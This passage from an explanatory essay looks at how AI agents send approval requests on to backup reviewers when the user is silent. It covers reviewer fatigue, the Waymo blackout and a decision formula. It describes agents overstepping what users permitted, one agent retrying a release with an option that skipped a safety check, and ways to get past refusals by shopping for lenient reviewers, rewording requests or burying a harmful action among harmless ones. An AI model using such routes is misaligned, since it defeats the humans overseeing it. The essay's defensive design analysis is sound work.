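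In that case the permission comes from the instruction, and the user's silence doesn't extend it. The agent may do whatever the instruction covers, but it can easily misjudge what that includes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a test of the classifier that approves or blocks actions in place of the user. The classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had detected the danger but treated something the user had said as broader permission than it was. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a set of code changes hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

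"Use your judgement" is even vaguer. The constitution limits what such an instruction permits, because Anthropic doesn't want Claude to take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even if somebody asks for them. At the online shop, a general instruction lets the agent rename a function, but not delete the old table of customer orders.

An agent shouldn't treat silence as refusal either, because an unanswered request should go to the next person and a refused one shouldn't. *Approval Workflows* does treat silence as refusal, but *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a catalogue of design decisions for the software around a model, objects that a timeout followed by a denial "answers for the person". In its design, the software never answers an approval request automatically. If the user stops the job while a request is open, the software withdraws the request and tells the model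 that nobody refused.

### Another person can answer

Many agents have only one user. The company that built the product usually can't answer in the user's place, and under the constitution, Claude should assume that this company isn't following the conversation live. A freelancer's agent therefore has nobody else to ask. It can send the freelancer a reminder or do other work in the meantime, as Codex's newer question tool allows. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes the same arrangement for approval requests, in which the software saves a snapshot of the action and resumes it with exactly the same details when the answer arrives.

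An organisation with dozens of helpers can run out of them too. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its driverless taxis there to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also asks remote staff to confirm that it can go, and it waits until somebody replies. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog, and some of the waiting cars added to the traffic jams.

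Waymo (2026) gave California's regulator a fuller account. The first signals failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, and at 5:55 Waymo suspended its service. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo adds that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

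People trying to reach Waymo from outside had the same problem. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) records that the city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. The calls took 2 hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. A disabled Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late.

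Trying a second helper wouldn't have got the cars moving, because the whole remote staff faced the same flood of requests. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (February 2026) put that staff at about 70 people on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That can be enough when few cars are unsure at once. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. But the cars' rule was to wait however long an answer took, so any delay in the staff's replies also held up the cars.

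Waymo's remedies mostly reduce how often its cars need to ask for help. An internal alert now warns of a sudden rise in requests about dead traffic lights, and the company can mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars enough context to proceed more often without asking. Waymo said at a March 2026 hearing that it had also begun to sort operational problems by priority, according to San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA).

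If a company's coding agents all send their questions to the same few engineers, the failure of a shared database may leave every agent that uses it unsure at the same time. The engineers' usual response times are then a poor guide to how long an agent will wait for an answer.

### The backup has the authority and knowledge to decide

An agent may gain little by re-routing a question whose right answer depends on one person's taste. Suppose the shop's agent asks the owner which of two photographs she prefers for the home page, and she doesn't reply. A colleague could answer within seconds, but his guess at her taste may be no better than the agent's. The agent might as well pick one, keep the other and tell her what it did. Re-routing makes more sense when someone else may know the answer. The accountant, for example, may know more than the engineer who started the job about whether the shop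 still needs its old orders for tax purposes.

The accountant may still have no right to approve the deletion. Someone who isn't allowed to delete the table shouldn't be able to get it deleted by approving the request of an agent that is. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with wide permissions acts for somebody with narrower ones. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends checking authority again at every privileged action, especially after handoffs, delays and retries. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) proposes that an agent can never delegate more authority than it holds, and that the chain of delegation stays visible. Both works are about authority that passes between agents, but the authority of a person who receives a re-routed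 request needs the same check, since the request has been through both a delay and a handoff.

Software can give the backup some of the missing knowledge. The snapshot in *Agent-First Tool API* contains the action, its details and an assessment of the risk. The backup also needs to know what the job is for and what will happen if nobody replies. It helps if the backup can do more than say yes or no. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a feature of Amazon's agent platform that hands control to a person, who can change an action's details or add information before it runs. The accountant could then have the agent archive the table instead of deleting it.

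Re-routing can also produce two answers to one request. The accountant might refuse at 3:20 p.m., and the engineer might land, switch on her phone and approve at 3:40. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* describes giving every request its own identifier so that the software can reject a second answer to the same request. Even a first answer can come too late if circumstances have changed. In *Faramesh* (2026), another proposed control system, the software adds a person's approval to its records, then checks the action again against the current rules before starting it. If another program has begun to use the old table in the meantime, a rule that protects tables in use would stop the deletion despite the approval.

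### Waiting costs less than a wrong default

If an agent can undo an action in a minute, it has little reason to interrupt anyone. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, sort agent actions into twelve classes, largely by how reversible they are. A draft is fully reversible, an email to a customer is hard to take back, and a payment is irreversible. Reid and colleagues likewise leave low-risk, reversible actions to automatic rules and keep human review for irreversible, new or high-impact ones.

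Some decisions can't wait for a person. A bank's fraud system, for example, has milliseconds to accept or decline a card payment, so it has to act within limits that people set beforehand. Hsu and colleagues say such a system should fall back on a safe state that the bank has tested, and notify a person afterwards. They argue that this may be safer than handing over to an unreliable person. Their argument is a serious challenge to re-routing, because the backup normally hasn't been following the job.

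This argument depends on the default having been tested. Waymo's cars had a cautious fallback of standing still and waiting for a reply. That is reasonable for one car at one junction, but it caused trouble when many cars did it in the same evening. A default that hasn't been tested under such conditions lacks the advantage that Hsu and colleagues describe.

So the premise is true mainly of actions that are hard to undo and can wait a few minutes. Even then, the comparison depends on the agent's default. Deleting the table by mistake could be very expensive, while leaving it alone costs the shop only what it loses from the delay.

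### Extra requests do not spoil the answers

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users accept 93% of its permission prompts and that some stop reading them closely. If each request makes the next answer a little less careful, asking more people more often could make an agent more dangerous. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models this effect.

Turan collected 125 actions that a coding agent might take, many of them chosen because they are hard to judge, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Fixed rules scored the clear cases for risk, and a language model scored the rest. Actions above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer and the others ran without review. If n is the number of actions the reviewer has seen so far and C is the reviewer's capacity, the chance of catching a dangerous action is:

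```
r(n) = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (n − C),     for n above C
r(n) = 1,                                            for n up to C
```

The reviewer's performance starts at 100% and drops two percentage points with each action beyond the capacity until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, it reaches 20% at the 65th action. Turan then varied the threshold to find the safest share of actions to send to the reviewer.

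| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 actions | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 actions | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 actions | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety is highest well short of full escalation, Turan's term for sending every action to a person. Miss rates are high throughout because the scoring was poor on such hard cases. The scoring could catch every dangerous action only by also flagging almost every safe one.

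The risk scores were measured and the labels are one person's judgements, but the fatigue is simulated and no reviewer took part. Turan chose the shape of the curve, and the paper acknowledges that the peak follows from that choice. With a capacity of 125 or more, the simulated reviewer would never tire, and sending everything would be safest.

The paper also reports moderate agreement among three raters about which actions are risky. Fleiss' kappa was 0.52, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. But the raters were a language model playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer, and human reviewers might agree more or less.

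Evidence from real users is more limited. The Singapore Consensus cites measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users let more actions through automatically but also interrupted their agents more often. That could reflect a change in how they supervise rather than fatigue. The hospital studies of alert fatigue don't settle the question either.

Even if Turan's curve is right, it describes one reviewer who sees every action, whereas re-routing can bring in a fresh reviewer. Suppose two people, each with a capacity of 50, share the 125 actions equally, and the dangerous ones come at regular intervals. On Turan's curve, they miss about 3% of the dangerous actions, compared with about 36% for one person who reviews all 125. The gain disappears if the backup already has a full queue. It shrinks if the first reviewer ignores most requests, because those requests go to the backup, as pages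 do when a tired primary stops answering.

Attackers can also exploit a tired reviewer. Turan simulated an attack that hides one harmful action among harmless ones, against a reviewer with a capacity of 25. When the software sent 88% of the harmless actions for review, 50 harmless actions were enough to get the harmful one approved 40% of the time. When it sent only 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions.

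Reid and colleagues recommend a maximum load for each reviewer. An organisation that exceeds it has to slow its agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. The researchers also suggest adding known bad requests to the queue to see whether reviewers catch them, so that the organisation can measure the fatigue curve instead of assuming it.

### Asking until someone agrees

An agent that can ask several people has several chances to get approval, and it could use them without any bad intentions. In one incident Anthropic logged, an agent's attempt to release software failed a safety check, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check.

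Suppose each person has a 73% chance of answering in time, and one in ten answers to a dangerous request wrongly approves it. If a refusal only sends the request to the next person, the chance that someone approves it grows with each person added to the list, but if a refusal ends the chain, that chance never exceeds 10%.

| People on the list | Wrong approval if a refusal moves the request on | Wrong approval if a refusal ends the chain |
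|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 7% |
| 3 | 20% | 10% |
| 5 | 32% | 10% |
| 10 | 53% | 10% |

Ending the chain at the first refusal is therefore the most important safeguard. An approval screen also can't copy the reject button of a paging service, which only means that this responder can't take the page. Refusing an agent's request is a decision, so the reviewer needs separate buttons for "no" and "ask somebody else". The second button lets them continue the chain without refusing the request. If a refusal was a mistake, a person should reopen the request, not the agent.

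People should also fix the order in advance, so that the agent can't go to the most lenient reviewer first. Of Turan's simulated raters, the cautious one labelled 45 of the 125 actions safe and the pragmatic one labelled 87 safe. If each approved only what it had labelled safe, an agent could nearly double its approvals by asking the pragmatic one instead of the cautious one. A fixed order doesn't fully prevent this, because the agent may still control when it asks. If the first person on the list is strict and goes home at five, a request sent at six will reach the second.

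An agent can also get around a refusal by rewording its request. If it can't delete the table, it might ask to "free up disk space" and name the table further down. A record of earlier requests helps if the next reviewer can see that someone already refused to let the agent delete the same data. Microsoft's software records who approved a request, and AARM requires a record of why the software held an action back and how the matter ended. The software has to compare what the two requests would do, since their wording may differ completely.

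The record can also mislead. Anthropic's classifier sometimes treated approval of a similar action as consent to a new one, so reviewers should see exactly what somebody approved or refused.

Claude Code's auto mode lets Claude try again after the classifier blocks an action. Claude gets the reason for the block and an instruction to look for a safer way without trying to get around it. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and turns to the user. Anthropic allows retries because the classifier blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, and a long job would rarely finish if each mistake ended it. But if a dangerous action had an independent 17% chance of getting through each time, it would have a 43% chance of getting through in three attempts. The true figure is probably lower, since the classifier is likely to block the same action twice. Attempts with human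 reviewers are closer to independent, because the reviewers may be in different moods and know different things.

For the most serious actions, Microsoft's software can require several people to agree. If two out of three must approve and each wrongly approves one dangerous request in ten, the chance of a wrong approval falls to 2.8% when all three answer. But requiring two people instead of one also lowers the chance that enough people answer within the time limit, from 98% to 82%.

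### A rule for deciding

A short formula can compare asking a backup with taking the default now. Let L be the expected loss from taking the default now. If the agent asks a backup instead, the backup answers with probability p, and the answer has an expected loss of e because the backup knows less than the original user. The wait lasts w minutes on average, and each minute adds c to the loss. Interrupting the backup adds k. If the backup doesn't answer, the agent takes the default.

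```
take the default now:   L
ask the backup first:   cw + k + p × e + (1 − p) × L

re-route if             p(L − e) > cw + k
```

Suppose the shop's engineer is on a plane in the afternoon and a colleague is at work. In the earlier model with a five-minute timeout, the colleague answers with probability 0.73 and the average wait is 2.7 minutes. If a less informed answer costs $40, each minute of delay $5 and an interruption $20, the wait and the interruption together cost $5 × 2.7 + $20 = $33.50.

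| Question | Loss from the default, L | Expected gain from asking, p(L − e) | Cost of asking, cw + k | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May I delete the old table? The default is no, and the release slips by a day | $200 | $116.80 | $33.50 | Re-route |
| Must the old function name keep working? The default is yes, and somebody tidies up later | $60 | $14.60 | $33.50 | Take the default |

With these costs, re-routing pays off when L is above about $86.

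The result can be different at 3 a.m. If the colleague takes twice as long to answer, p falls to 0.51 and w rises to 3.5 minutes. If being woken is also as bad as losing $100, the gain from asking about the table is $81 and the cost is $118, so the agent should leave the table alone and not wake anyone. The threshold for waking somebody is about $270.

The formula also gives the right answer for the photographs. If the colleague's guess is no better than the agent's, e equals L, and asking gains nothing, however easy it is.

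High stakes don't always favour asking. If a backup has a 2% chance of wrongly approving a deletion that would cost the shop $10,000, that adds $200 to e. Refusing to delete the old table would cost only $200, so the added risk cancels the whole benefit of asking. Re-routing a destructive request makes sense when refusing is expensive or the backup is very reliable. Otherwise, the agent should refuse and let the user decide later.

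k should include the reviewer's fatigue. In Turan's model, once a reviewer is past capacity, each extra request makes every later answer two percentage points less reliable, down to a floor. If two later requests that day contain mistakes that would cost $1,000 each, one more request now adds 2 × 0.02 × $1,000 = $40 to k, which raises the threshold from $86 to about $141.

The agent could also wait for the engineer to land, which the comparison leaves out. At $5 a minute, a three-hour wait costs $900. If the agent can do other work in the meantime and the delay costs only 10 cents a minute, the wait costs $18, and the agent gets an answer from the person who knows most. Asking the colleague about the table would still cost about $103 on average. Software that lets an agent keep working therefore weakens the case for re-routing, at least when the user will be back in a few hours.

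Nobody will know these amounts exactly, and the agent shouldn't estimate them because it may be biased towards finishing its task. The organisation can instead set rough values in advance for each class of action, and correct them when it sees how often backups answer and how often they are wrong.

### The end of the chain

An agent needs a default no matter how many backups it can ask. If each backup has the 27% chance of not answering given earlier, three independent backups still leave about 2% of requests unanswered, and adding more never brings that share to zero.

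A longer list also helps less than this calculation suggests, because silence is evidence that a shared fault has cut everyone off. Take the earlier 5% chance of such a fault and the question about the old table:

| Who has not answered so far | Chance that the next person answers | Expected gain from asking | Cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer | 61% | $98 | $35 |
| The engineer and one backup | 29% | $47 | $40 |
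| The engineer and two backups | 5% | $8 | $44 |

Asking takes longer when the message never reaches someone, because the agent waits the full five minutes. If three people have not answered, the agent should stop asking, even if the list has more names.

What happens next differs between products. Microsoft's software denies the request. When Claude Code runs without a screen and reaches its limit of blocked actions, it ends the process because there is no user to ask. The design in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* waits indefinitely. This avoids answering for anyone, but it is still a default, because the table stays and the work that depends on it doesn't get done. In AARM, actions that depend on a held action wait too, and once too many are waiting, the software denies any new ones.

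Some of the effort that would go into listing more backup responders is better spent on improving the default. The shop's agent could rename the old table and keep it for 30 days instead of deleting it. If anything still needs the table, an engineer can restore the old name within a minute. If the shop let its agents do this without asking, the release would go out on time while the engineer was still on the flight.
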